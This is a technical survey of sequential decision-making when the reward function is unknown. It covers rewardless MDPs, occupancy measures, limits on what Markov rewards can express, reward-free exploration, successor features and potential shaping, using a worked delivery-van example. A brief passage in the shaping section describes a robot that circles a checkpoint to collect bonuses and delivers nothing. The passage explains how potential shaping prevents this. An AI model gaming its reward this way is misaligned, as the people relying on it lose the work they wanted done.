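# Reward as an unknown parameter in sequential decision-making

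## Markov decision processes without a reward function

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of choice over time. An agent acts, the situation changes, partly by chance, and the agent acts again. Operations researchers use MDPs for stock control and queues, and they are the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Most of the model describes the world, specifically which situations can arise and how likely each action is to lead from one to another. The rest is a reward function, which assigns a number to how good the results are. Textbook methods take both parts as known and look for the best way to act. Work going back to the 1960s keeps the description of the world but treats the reward as unknown.

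### The parts of the model

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines a Markov decision process by six parts. The first two are a set of states S and a set of actions A. For each state and action, the transition function τ gives the probability of each next state, and the start distribution μ gives the probability of each first state. The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces rewards more the later they arrive. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

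Suppose a van driver at a depot has three actions. Action a always leads to place X, action b leads to X or Y with probability 1/2 each, and action c leads to Z. The run ends when the van arrives. So the model has four states (the depot, X, Y and Z), the start distribution puts probability 1 on the depot, and the driver makes only one choice.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always take b" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin between a and c. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. "Always take b" can produce two trajectories, one ending at X and one at Y. The return of a trajectory ξ is the discounted sum of its rewards:

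G(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The expected return of a policy π is the average of G over the trajectories that π can produce, each weighted by its probability. Van Roy (2025) explains in the lecture notes *Objectives* that the average is necessary because returns are used to compare trajectories, but the agent has to pick a policy before it receives any reward.

Van Roy also interprets γ as the probability that the agent survives after each step. Its undiscounted total, averaged over all possible lifespans, then equals the discounted sum. With γ = 0.9, the average lifespan is ten steps. The van makes a single trip, so the example needs no discounting and γ = 1.

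### Taking the reward out

A rewardless MDP, written MDP\R, is an MDP with R removed and everything else kept. To draw a trajectory, one takes a start state from μ, actions from the policy and next states from τ. None of these steps uses R, so every policy still has a definite probability of producing each trajectory, and the van still reaches Y half the time under b. Without R, however, there is no basis for preferring one policy to another. Each candidate reward, meaning each function that could be the true one as far as the agent knows, gives its own expected return J_R(π), and two candidates can rank the same policies in opposite orders.

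In Van Roy's notes, an MDP consists only of states, actions and transition probabilities. The reward is chosen separately afterwards, so it is easy to detach. In Tetris, one natural reward is the number of rows a move clears, and another is zero except for a very large penalty when the game ends. The blocks fall the same way under either reward. In a model of an investor who decides how much wealth to spend each period, a reward equal to the amount spent encourages behaviour that risks very low spending later. A suitable concave function of the amount, under which each extra unit spent adds less reward, encourages more sensible behaviour.

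A Markov decision process without a reward function has several names. Abel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, call it a controlled Markov process. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write MDP/R and also use the term "world-model". Whether the definition includes the discount factor γ matters a little. Karwowski and colleagues keep γ in the MDP\R, while Armstrong and Mindermann list only states, actions, transitions and a fixed starting state. A discount factor can describe a chance of not surviving, which is a fact about the world, but it can equally describe impatience, which is a preference. If it describes impatience, keeping γ while dropping R assumes that we already know how patient someone is but nothing else about what they want.

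Transition probabilities are often uncertain as well as rewards, but Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, argue that the two kinds of uncertainty differ. A system's dynamics are often fairly stable and can be learned from records of past transitions. Rewards vary from user to user, and outside a few special settings nobody can observe them; Regan and Boutilier call the usual assumption that a learner receives them "a convenient fiction". Asking users to state their rewards is also unreliable. People find it very hard to turn preferences into exact numbers, and an MDP requires a number for every state and action. They also tend to confuse how good a state is in itself with how good it is as a route to other states. *Sensitivity analysis in Markov decision processes with uncertain reward parameters* gives the example of a shop that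 doesn't have an item in stock when a customer comes in for it. The shopkeeper can count customers much more easily than estimate the cost of disappointing them.

For the depot, let there be two candidate rewards, each paid on arrival:

| | at X | at Y | at Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| R2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The driver knows the roads, the odds and both rows of the table, and does not know which row is true.

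### When the agent cannot see the state

An MDP\R lets the agent see which state it is in. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, drops that assumption and defines a partially observable version, POMDP\R. It has finite sets of states, actions and observations, a transition distribution T, a start distribution T₀, and an observation distribution O that gives the probability of each observation in each state. Time runs in cycles. The agent chooses an action aₜ, the environment moves to a new state sₜ that the agent does not see, and the agent receives an observation oₜ drawn from O. All it has to go on is the history a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ, so a policy here maps histories, and no longer states, to probabilities of actions. The probability of a history under π is

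Σ T₀(s₀) ∏ₖ T(sₖ | sₖ₋₁, aₖ) O(oₖ | sₖ) π(aₖ | a₁o₁…aₖ₋₁oₖ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every sequence of hidden states that could lie behind the history. Again no reward appears in it.

In this version, a reward is a function from observations to numbers, and the agent's goal is the total R(o₁) + … + R(oₘ) up to a fixed horizon m. The true R is unknown but belongs to a finite set of candidates. The agent can calculate the reward each candidate would give for any history, but it never receives a number that would settle which candidate is right. Armstrong adds a rule that turns each complete history into probabilities over the candidates, so the agent's own actions can affect the reward it ends up with. When a reader asked how the set-up differed from an earlier one, Armstrong replied that it "adds nothing" and was notation for later posts. That is fair, but the set-up is useful because it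 states all the assumptions in one place.

The finite set is one of those assumptions, and other papers make different ones. Armstrong and Mindermann admit every function from state-action pairs to the interval from −1 to 1, so the candidates for the three actions at the depot form a solid cube. Regan and Boutilier admit every reward function that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, such as "the reward for X is between 0 and 11". One good piece of evidence can be enough to decide between two candidates, but with a continuum, evidence mostly narrows the range. A small set, however, may leave out the true reward function. If the reward for X is 6, a driver who considers only R1 and R2 will never discover that.

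### What a reward may depend on

Abel and colleagues let a reward depend on the state, on the state and action, or on the whole transition (state, action and next state), but not on anything earlier. Many authors pick one of these forms for convenience. This does little harm when the reward is known, but when it is unknown, the form determines which reward functions are candidates, as the depot example can show.

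R1 and R2 assign reward by the place reached. If R1 is rewritten as a function of state and action, action b gets a single reward of 8, the average of 11 for X and 5 for Y. Expected returns stay the same, but the separate rewards for X and Y can't be recovered from the 8. If roadworks then change the odds so that b leads to Y nine times in ten, the reward by place gives b an average of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 11 = 5.6. The reward by action still gives 8, which is wrong. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that one advantage of learning a reward over copying a policy is that the reward still applies when the noise in the transitions changes. The van example shows that this holds only if the reward is attached to the outcomes themselves, because an average over the old odds becomes wrong when the odds change.

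Transition rewards are the most permissive of the three because they allow the reward for reaching X by b to differ from the reward for reaching it by a. One candidate reward function might then assign 11 and 5 to the two outcomes of b, and another 13 and 3. Both average 8, so no policy's expected return can distinguish them. If rewards depend only on the state reached, raising the reward for X to 13 also raises the expected reward for a, so expected returns can distinguish the two candidates.

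Defining rewards on observations limits the candidate set in a different way. If the driver gets the same receipt at X and at Y, no function of the receipt can assign 11 to one and 5 to the other, so R1 is excluded even if it is the true reward.

Some goals depend on the past, such as a bonus for visiting X only if the van has already been to Y. The usual remedy, which Armstrong and Mindermann mention in a footnote, is to include the whole history in the state. This happens naturally in Van Roy's example of a language model solving a mathematics problem. The state is all the text so far, and each action appends one token (a character or a marker that ends the message). The reward is zero until the end of the message, when a verifiably correct solution earns a reward of one. Including the history always works in principle, but it multiplies the states. With three actions and three observations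 per step, there are 9 histories after one step and 59,049 after five, and an unrestricted reward could assign each a different value.

### Noise, hidden states and several objectives

Suppose X pays 11 on half of all days and nothing on the others, and the driver knows this. The reward is noisy, but its average of 5.5 is enough to calculate an expected return. Now suppose X either always pays 11 or always pays 0, and the driver considers the two equally likely. For a single trip, the driver faces the same odds in both cases. Over a hundred trips to X, the noisy reward brings in about 550, while the unknown one brings in either 1,100 or nothing.

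Silver's 1963 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, models the reward for a transition as normally distributed with a known variance σ² and an unknown mean. The analyst's uncertainty about that mean is also normal, with variance wσ². Before any data come in, the next reward therefore has variance σ² + wσ², where the first term is noise in the reward and the second is uncertainty about its mean. Observing k rewards leaves the first term unchanged and reduces the second to wσ²/(kw + 1). With w = 1, nine observations reduce it to a tenth of its initial value. Silver's analyst learns by observing rewards, but an MDP\R provides none, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as what a person does or says.

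A problem with an unknown reward can be rewritten as one with a known reward that depends on a hidden state. The state gains a hidden label, 1 or 2, that never changes, and the reward is R1 under label 1 and R2 under label 2. The reward function is now fully known and only the label is hidden. This translation is valid and often useful, but it requires a probability for each label, which an MDP\R with a bare set of candidate rewards does not include. It can also give the false impression that acting will reveal the label, as a mechanic learns about the wear inside a machine by running it and listening. A driver going to X observes the same things under R1 and R2, so she can't learn the label from any number of trips unless the model includes some channel that carries information about the reward, such as a person she can ask.

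With several known objectives, by contrast, there may be nothing to find out. If R1 and R2 were the earnings of two partners in the firm, both would be true, and the open question would be how to weigh one partner against the other. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a similar problem, using the example of driving, where it is easy to name what matters but hard to write down the trade-offs. They model an expert driver's reward as a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. Here the reward is unknown, because only one set of weights is the expert's.

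Another related setting is reward-free reinforcement learning, in which the reward is missing only at first. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) studies a version in which the transition probabilities are also unknown. The learner explores for a number of episodes without seeing any reward, and must then be able to produce a policy within ε of the best for any reward function it is given. It doesn't have to infer the reward, because it is later given the exact reward function.

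### Where the idea came from

Operations researchers studied this problem first. Silver observed in 1963 that practically all applications of Markov processes treated the rewards and transition probabilities as exactly known, called this "a very debatable assumption", and put probability distributions on both. White and El-Deib (1986), in *Parameter Imprecision in Finite State, Finite Action Dynamic Programs*, assumed that an unknown parameter of the reward lies in a given set, without assigning probabilities to its values. The parameter stays fixed, and no further information about it arrives once the process has begun. They computed every policy that is optimal for at least one value in the set. *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000) placed upper and lower bounds on both rewards and transition probabilities.

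A second line of work infers the reward from observed behaviour. Course slides from McGill University (2024) trace it to 1964, when Kalman posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find the objective for which a given controller is optimal, and solved it for systems with a single input. Stuart Russell introduced the problem to reinforcement learning in 1998 as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). According to Arora and Doshi, he had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) then stated the problem for MDPs, characterised the set of all rewards under which an observed policy is optimal, and found that set to be awkwardly large. Regan and Boutilier draw on both lines, since their set of feasible rewards can come from an expert's bounds, answers to questions,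 or observed behaviour.

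## From a policy to its expected return under every candidate reward

As the previous section explained, an MDP\R is enough to determine how likely each policy is to produce each trajectory. For a trajectory ξ that runs through s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, the probability under a policy π is

P(ξ | π) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) τ(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) τ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The first factor in a trajectory's probability is the chance of starting in s₀. Each step adds the chance that the policy picks that action and the chance that the action leads to that next state. No factor contains a reward, so we can calculate the probabilities once and use them for every candidate.

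### Occupancy measures

Most processes have far too many trajectories to list. If the reward depends only on the current transition, though, nobody needs the list, because it is enough to know how often a policy makes each transition. The occupancy measure of π is a vector η_π with one entry for each combination of state, action and next state:

η_π(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′ | π)

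Each entry is the expected number of times that π makes the transition, with an occurrence at step t counting as γᵗ. The expected return is a sum over steps of the average reward at each step:

J_R(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′ | π) R(s, a, s′),

where the inner sum runs over all transitions. Bounded rewards and a γ below 1 make it safe to swap the two sums, as do runs of limited length. R(s, a, s′) doesn't depend on t, so it comes out in front of the sum over steps, and what remains behind it is exactly the entry of η_π. Hence

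J_R(π) = Σ η_π(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′) = η_π · R.

The policy and the dynamics enter only through η_π, and the candidate reward enters only through R. At the depot, both candidates pay by the place reached, so one entry per place is enough:

| Action | X | Y | Z | Return under R1 | Return under R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

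The expected return of b under R1 is 1/2 × 11 + 1/2 × 5 = 8. The expected returns under (R1, R2) are (11, 0) for a, (8, 2) for b and (4, 4) for c.

The formula is linear in both the occupancy vector and the reward function. A driver who tosses a coin to choose between a and c has the occupancy vector (1/2, 0, 1/2), halfway between those of a and c, and her returns of 7.5 and 2 are halfway between theirs. A reward function halfway between R1 and R2 gives returns of 5.5, 5 and 4, the averages of the two columns.

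If the van goes out every morning and the discount factor γ is 0.9 per day, the entry for X under "always b" is 1/2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5. The entry for Y is also 5, and the expected return under R1 is 80. The entries add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies each entry by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1, as probabilities do.

Occupancy measures don't record how steps are correlated with one another. Suppose one driver tosses a coin every morning to choose between a and c, while a second driver tosses it only on the first morning and then repeats the same action forever. Their trajectories are very different, but on any given morning each has an even chance of going to X. Their occupancy measures are therefore identical, and so are their expected returns under every candidate reward.

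### The polytope and its corners

An occupancy measure has to respect the dynamics. The discounted number of visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted number of arrivals:

Σₐ η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) η(s, a),

where η(s, a) adds up the entries for all next states, and the sum on the right runs over all states and actions. These equations are linear. Together with the requirement that no entry is negative, they cut out a polytope, a flat-sided solid like a cube or a pyramid, usually in many more dimensions. Every point of the polytope corresponds to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability η(s, a)/Σₐ′ η(s, a′). In states that it never visits, any choice will do.

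Karwowski and colleagues describe the same solid as a polytope, the convex hull of finitely many points, one for each deterministic policy (a policy that always takes the same action in a given state). They note that it has at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. With 10 states and 4 actions, each point has 40 coordinates, one per state-action pair, but the polytope has at most 30 dimensions. Some changes to the reward therefore raise or lower every policy's return by the same amount. Potential shaping, covered in the next section, is one such change. At the depot, only one state offers a choice, among three actions, so the polytope is a triangle with a, b and c at its corners.

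*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that randomising policies never sit at a corner in processes that count the average cost per step. A policy that randomises in a state it visits can be split into two policies that differ only in that state. The original policy's occupancy measure lies on the line segment strictly between theirs, so it cannot be a corner. Its position on the segment need not match the action probabilities, because one action may bring the agent back to the state sooner than another. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also proves the converse, that every deterministic policy sits at a corner.

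For a fixed R, the expected return is a linear function on the polytope, and a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner. So for any R, at least one deterministic policy is optimal. Under R1 that policy is a, and under R2 it is c. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are over a million deterministic policies, but we can find an optimal one without trying them all. Maximising a linear function under linear constraints is a linear programming problem, which fast methods can solve.

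This result applies to one reward at a time and doesn't determine what the driver should do while she is unsure which candidate is true. Action b isn't optimal under R1 or R2, but it is undominated because no other policy does at least as well under both candidates and better under one.

### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Linearity also limits what a reward function can ask for. Suppose the van makes two trips a day, and its owner wants it to go to X once and to Z once, in either order. The state records whether it is morning or afternoon, but not where the van went earlier. Write "ac" for the policy that takes a in the morning and c in the afternoon, and name the others in the same way. The owner approves of ac and ca and disapproves of aa and cc. An even mix of ac and ca takes each action on half of the mornings and half of the afternoons, and so does an even mix of aa and cc. The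 two mixes share an occupancy measure, so for every reward function

J(ac) + J(ca) = J(aa) + J(cc).

If both approved policies beat both disapproved ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No reward function on these states can express the owner's wish, even one that assigns different rewards in the morning and the afternoon.

This is a delivery version of a task from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, in which Abel and colleagues treat a task as a set of acceptable policies or as a ranking of policies or trajectories. They prove that some tasks of each type can't be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the current transition. Another example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. They also give a test for any given set of acceptable policies. It computes the occupancy measures of the acceptable policies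 and of every policy that differs from one of them by a single action, then uses linear programming to look for a reward that separates the two groups. The failures also occur outside carefully constructed examples. When Abel and colleagues ran the test on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, some sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

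*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which preferences between probability distributions over histories a Markov reward can express. Four of its conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory: the preferences must rank every pair, contain no cycles, stay the same when both options are mixed with a common third one, and have break-even points. The fifth is that putting the same transition in front of two histories may weaken the preference between them, by a factor between 0 and 1, but may not reverse it. A preference relation has a Markov reward, with a discount factor that can vary by transition, if and only if it satisfies all five. The owner of the van breaks the fifth condition, because she prefers an afternoon at Z after a morning at X, but an afternoon at X after a morning at Z.

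Some goals with several objectives also can't be expressed by a single reward function. Suppose the driver wants the highest return under R1 while keeping her expected return under R2 at or above 1. Her best policy is an even coin toss between a and b, which returns 9.5 under R1 and 1 under R2. But under any single reward function, the coin toss earns the average of what a and b earn, so it can never be strictly better than both. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves more generally that one reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking is equivalent to ranking by a fixed weighted sum of them. Ranking policies by the lower of their two returns usually fails this condition too. It meets the condition at the depot because no policy there earns more under R2 than under R1, so ranking by the lower return is the same as ranking by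 R2.

Skalse and Abate prove similar limits for risk aversion and for instructions about what must remain possible. In general, no Markov reward can make an agent value each further unit of total return less than the last. The depot is an exception because each run gives a reward only once, so lowering the 11 is enough. An instruction to stay able to get back to the starting state has an equivalent reward in any one environment, but no single reward works in all of them, and writing the reward for a given environment requires knowing in advance which states the agent can get back from.

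How much these limits matter depends on what it means to express a task. If it only means making one chosen policy optimal, every deterministic policy has a suitable reward. Skalse and Abate require the reward to capture the whole ranking of policies, arguing that learning algorithms rarely find the optimum in complex environments, so the order of good but suboptimal policies matters. The limits also matter for inferring an unknown reward, because most reward-learning methods fit a single Markov reward to their data. If no such reward captures a person's preferences, every candidate is wrong, and more data can only lead to the least bad one.

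The two main remedies both change the model. The first is the familiar one of including the past in the state. Once the state records the morning's destination, the owner's wish is easy to reward. The second is to use several reward signals at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that a vector of rewards can single out every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra power comes from giving up at least one of their axioms. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) keeps the polytope but replaces the linear objective with a convex function of the occupancy measure, which covers aims such as visiting all states evenly.

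### Exploring before anyone names a reward

So far the agent has known the transition probabilities. In reward-free reinforcement learning, introduced in the previous section, it has to learn them before it receives a reward. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, study this setting for a process with S states and A actions that restarts after each episode of H steps. After exploring, the agent enters a planning phase, in which it can no longer act and must find a policy within ε of the best from its recorded transitions alone. An adversary may choose the reward after seeing those transitions.

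For each state and each step, Jin and colleagues' algorithm creates an artificial reward that is 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. The best policy for this reward is the one most likely to reach that state at that step, and an existing learning algorithm finds it approximately. The agent then collects data by running randomly chosen policies from among those it has found, and estimates each transition probability from counts. If no policy reaches a state more than once in a million episodes, the agent cannot learn much about it, but for the same reason the state hardly affects any policy's return. They show that with enough data, the estimated process gives the expected return of every policy to within ε, for every reward function with values between 0 and 1.

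This takes at most about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. Any algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes. When the reward is known, about H²SA/ε² are enough. So with 100 states, not knowing the reward in advance multiplies the number of episodes needed by at least about 100.

The extra factor of S arises because the agent must learn whole distributions instead of averages. Suppose b could lead to any of 1,000 places. A driver who knows the payments needs to estimate only one number, the average payment from b, and her error after n trips is roughly 1/√n. A driver who doesn't know the payments has to learn the odds of all 1,000 places, and some reward function has high payments exactly where her estimates are too high and low payments where they are too low. Under that reward, her error is roughly √(1000/n), so she needs about 1,000 times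 as many trips. In general, the agent needs about S/ε² observations for each of the SA state-action pairs.

The lower bound of Jin and colleagues depends on allowing the reward to be any function. They left open whether the agent could avoid the extra factor of S if a single reward were fixed in advance but hidden during exploration. The dependence on the episode length, H, was easier to reduce. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an algorithm that needs about S²A/ε² episodes, with only a logarithmic dependence on H, when ε is measured relative to the total reward.

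Learning about each state separately is impractical when there are millions of them, so theorists also study linear MDPs, in which transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of d known features of each state-action pair. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* gives a reward-free algorithm for this setting that needs about d²H⁵/ε² episodes. It also proves that some linear MDPs require at least about d²H²/ε² episodes even if the agent knows the reward. In the worst case, then, knowing the reward can reduce the number of episodes only by powers of H. This is consistent with the factor of S above, because an ordinary table of states and actions is a special case of a linear MDP, with d = SA, and the lower bound for linear MDPs need not apply to it.

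An agent often doesn't need to prepare for every conceivable reward. In *Multi-Reward Best Policy Identification*, Russo and Vannella (2024) assume that the agent has a finite list of rewards and must find the best policy for each with high confidence. For example, the operator of a radio network may want to maximise throughput on one occasion and coverage on another. Russo and Vannella derive a lower bound on the number of observations needed from a game between the agent and an opponent. The agent chooses how often to visit each state-action pair, and the opponent chooses a reward from the list and a false model of the dynamics, close to the truth, under which a different policy would be best. The agent must gather enough data to rule out every such model.

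Solving this game exactly is too hard, so their algorithm, MR-NaS, solves a simpler version that requires somewhat more data than necessary. If the agent visits all pairs equally often, the amount of data it needs grows with SA and with one over the square of the smallest gap between a best action and the next best, over all rewards on the list. At the depot, the gap is 3 under R1 (11 against 8) and 2 under R2 (4 against 2). This bound avoids the extra factor of S, but a single reward with a nearly tied decision can greatly increase the data needed for the whole list. In tests on small environments that are hard to explore, MR-NaS found the best policies efficiently, and the data it collected also worked for rewards outside the list when the list was diverse enough.

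### Successor features

An agent can also store the consequences of its policies instead of the dynamics. For a process with finitely many states, the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, records the expected discounted number of future visits to each state from each starting state. It therefore contains a policy's occupancy measure for every starting state, and multiplying it by a reward on states gives the policy's value from each of them.

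With many states, that table becomes too large. Successor features shrink it by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, R = φ · w. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, define the successor features of a policy as the expected discounted sum of φ after taking action a in state s:

ψ_π(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π]

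The value of that action, if the agent follows π afterwards, is ψ_π(s, a) · w. When the reward changes, only w changes, so evaluating a stored policy takes one dot product. An agent with several stored policies can also improve on them by taking, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of them.

If the two features are R1 and R2 themselves, the successor features of the depot's three actions are (11, 0), (8, 2) and (4, 4), the same pairs as before. They give the exact return for any weighted sum of R1 and R2, but can give the wrong return for other rewards. Suppose the true reward is 10 at Y and nothing elsewhere, so that b earns 5 on average and the other actions earn nothing. The closest weighted sum of R1 and R2, by squared error over the three places, gives about 0.5 at X and about 5 at both Y and Z. An agent relying on it chooses c, expects about 5, and gets 0. No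 choice of weights can correct this because the two features barely distinguish Y from Z.

Evaluating old policies is also easier than finding the best new one. Universal successor features address the harder problem by training a family of policies, one for each weight vector z, each meant to be optimal for the reward with those weights. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) states the guarantee for the ideal case: for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features, the policy trained for its weights is optimal. For other rewards, performance depends on how well the features were chosen.

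### Zero-shot methods

Di Ventura and colleagues call a method zero-shot if, given a reward, it produces a policy without further training, planning or heavy computation. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, since some accepted methods search stored policies at test time, which takes longer as the collection grows. Researchers call a model trained for this purpose a behavioural foundation model, by analogy with language models that learn once from broad data and then handle many tasks.

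Some of these models train on made-up rewards. Functional reward encoding, for example, samples goal-reaching rewards, linear rewards and rewards given by random neural networks, compresses each into a short vector, and learns to act well given that vector. The hope is that the real reward will resemble something in this mixture. The mixture determines which rewards the model handles well, so choosing it is another case of choosing a candidate set, as discussed in the previous section.

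Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, learn the features and the policies together. A network F takes a state, an action and a vector z that labels a policy. A second network, B, takes a possible future state s′. Training adjusts them until

F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ≈ M(s, a, s′)/ρ(s′),

where M is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ under the policy labelled z, and ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the reference data. The value of an action under a reward r is the sum of M(s, a, s′) r(s′) over future states. Substituting the product of F and B turns this sum into F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r is the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the reference data. As *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) explains, the agent only needs to compute z_r from states labelled with their rewards, and then take the action with the largest F(s, a, z_r) ·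 z_r in each state.

The approach works on bodies as complicated as a humanoid robot's. *BFM-Zero* (2025) controls one with a model trained in simulation without task rewards, with the help of recordings of human motion. At test time, a user can prompt the model with a reward function or a movement to copy. The recordings steer training towards human-like behaviour, so the model doesn't treat all rewards alike.

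Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) largely answer no to the question in their title, *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* For a finite process, the table of expected future visits between state-action pairs has full rank, meaning that none of its rows is a weighted sum of the others. A product of F and B can reproduce the table exactly only if their vectors have at least as many entries as there are state-action pairs. A process with 100 states and 4 actions needs 400 entries, and a continuous process would need infinitely many. With shorter vectors, there is always some reward for which the error in the predicted values is arbitrarily large, and larger networks don't remove this error. The driver who chose c when the reward was given only at Y is a small example of the same problem.

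F is also hard to train because its target moves as the network learns. F determines which policy belongs to z, and that policy determines the future visits that F must predict. Zheng and colleagues avoid this circularity by predicting future visits only for the fixed policy that produced the data. Given a reward, their agent takes the action that would be best if it followed that fixed policy from then on, which is a single step of policy improvement. On small test problems, this one-step version reached errors 100,000 times smaller than the original method. Across ten control tasks, two of them based on images, its zero-shot performance was 24% better on average. A single step of improvement usually falls short of the optimal policy, so the result suggests that, on these tasks, the harm from the original method's unstable training outweighs the benefit of aiming for the optimal policy.

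Other simpler training methods may also be enough. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) learns features by predicting the next state in compressed form. With this objective alone, the features collapse and zero-shot performance is poor. Adding a penalty that keeps the features distinct makes the method competitive with methods that estimate future visits directly.

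The data matter as much as the method. A model can't plan a route to states missing from its data, so *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) sends the agent where the model's predictions are most uncertain, which reduces the amount of data it needs. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy for a new reward is approximately optimal only if its label z_r falls within the range of labels z sampled during training.

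Zheng and colleagues also check F without knowing the right answer. In a process that never ends, doubling a reward or adding a constant to it everywhere doesn't change the best policy. A correct F must therefore give the same output for the original and altered rewards, and a trained F that doesn't has not converged.

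## When two reward functions are equivalent, and how far apart others are

Doubling a reward function leaves the best policy unchanged, and so do many other changes. These changes matter when the reward is unknown, because data about behaviour usually can't distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Often the distinction isn't needed. A driver who only wants the best action can use any reward function with the same best action as the true one. She needs a closer match if she has to compare second-best options or if the roads change.

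### Three degrees of agreement

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies but little else in common. Under R1, actions a, b and c return 11, 8 and 4. If the reward for Y were −1 instead of 5, b would return 5 instead of 8, and a would still be best.

A stricter standard requires two reward functions to rank all policies in the same order, including policies that randomise. R1 and the version with −1 at Y both put a first, b second and c third, yet they fail this standard. An even coin toss between a and c returns 7.5 on average under both, which is worse than b under R1 but better than b when the reward at Y is −1. So a ranking of all policies fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between the actions' returns as well as their order. Under R1, b's return lies four sevenths of the way from c's to a's, and the same must be true under any reward function that ranks all policies as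 R1 does.

Under the strictest standard, two reward functions are equivalent only if they rank policies the same way in every environment, whatever the transition probabilities. Two functions that give the same ranking under one set of probabilities can give different rankings when those probabilities change, for example when roadworks make delays more likely.

### Potential shaping

Programmers often add interim rewards to help a learner that would otherwise wait a long time for its first success. If a delivery robot gets 10 points whenever it reaches a checkpoint, however, it may do better by circling the checkpoint than by delivering anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in such schemes to bonuses of the wrong form. The right form, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward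 to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With Φ = 10 at the checkpoint, Φ = 0 elsewhere and γ = 0.9, the robot gains 9 when it arrives and loses 10 when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9, and circling earns nothing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still carry positive bonuses, even though the discounted sum cancels.

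The proof that shaping is harmless is short. Over a trajectory of n steps, the added terms sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

Each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

G′(ξ) = G(ξ) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the process never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, so shaping lowers the return of every trajectory from s₀ by exactly Φ(s₀). A policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives this argument and notes that it holds for any transition probabilities, so shaping meets the strictest of the three standards.

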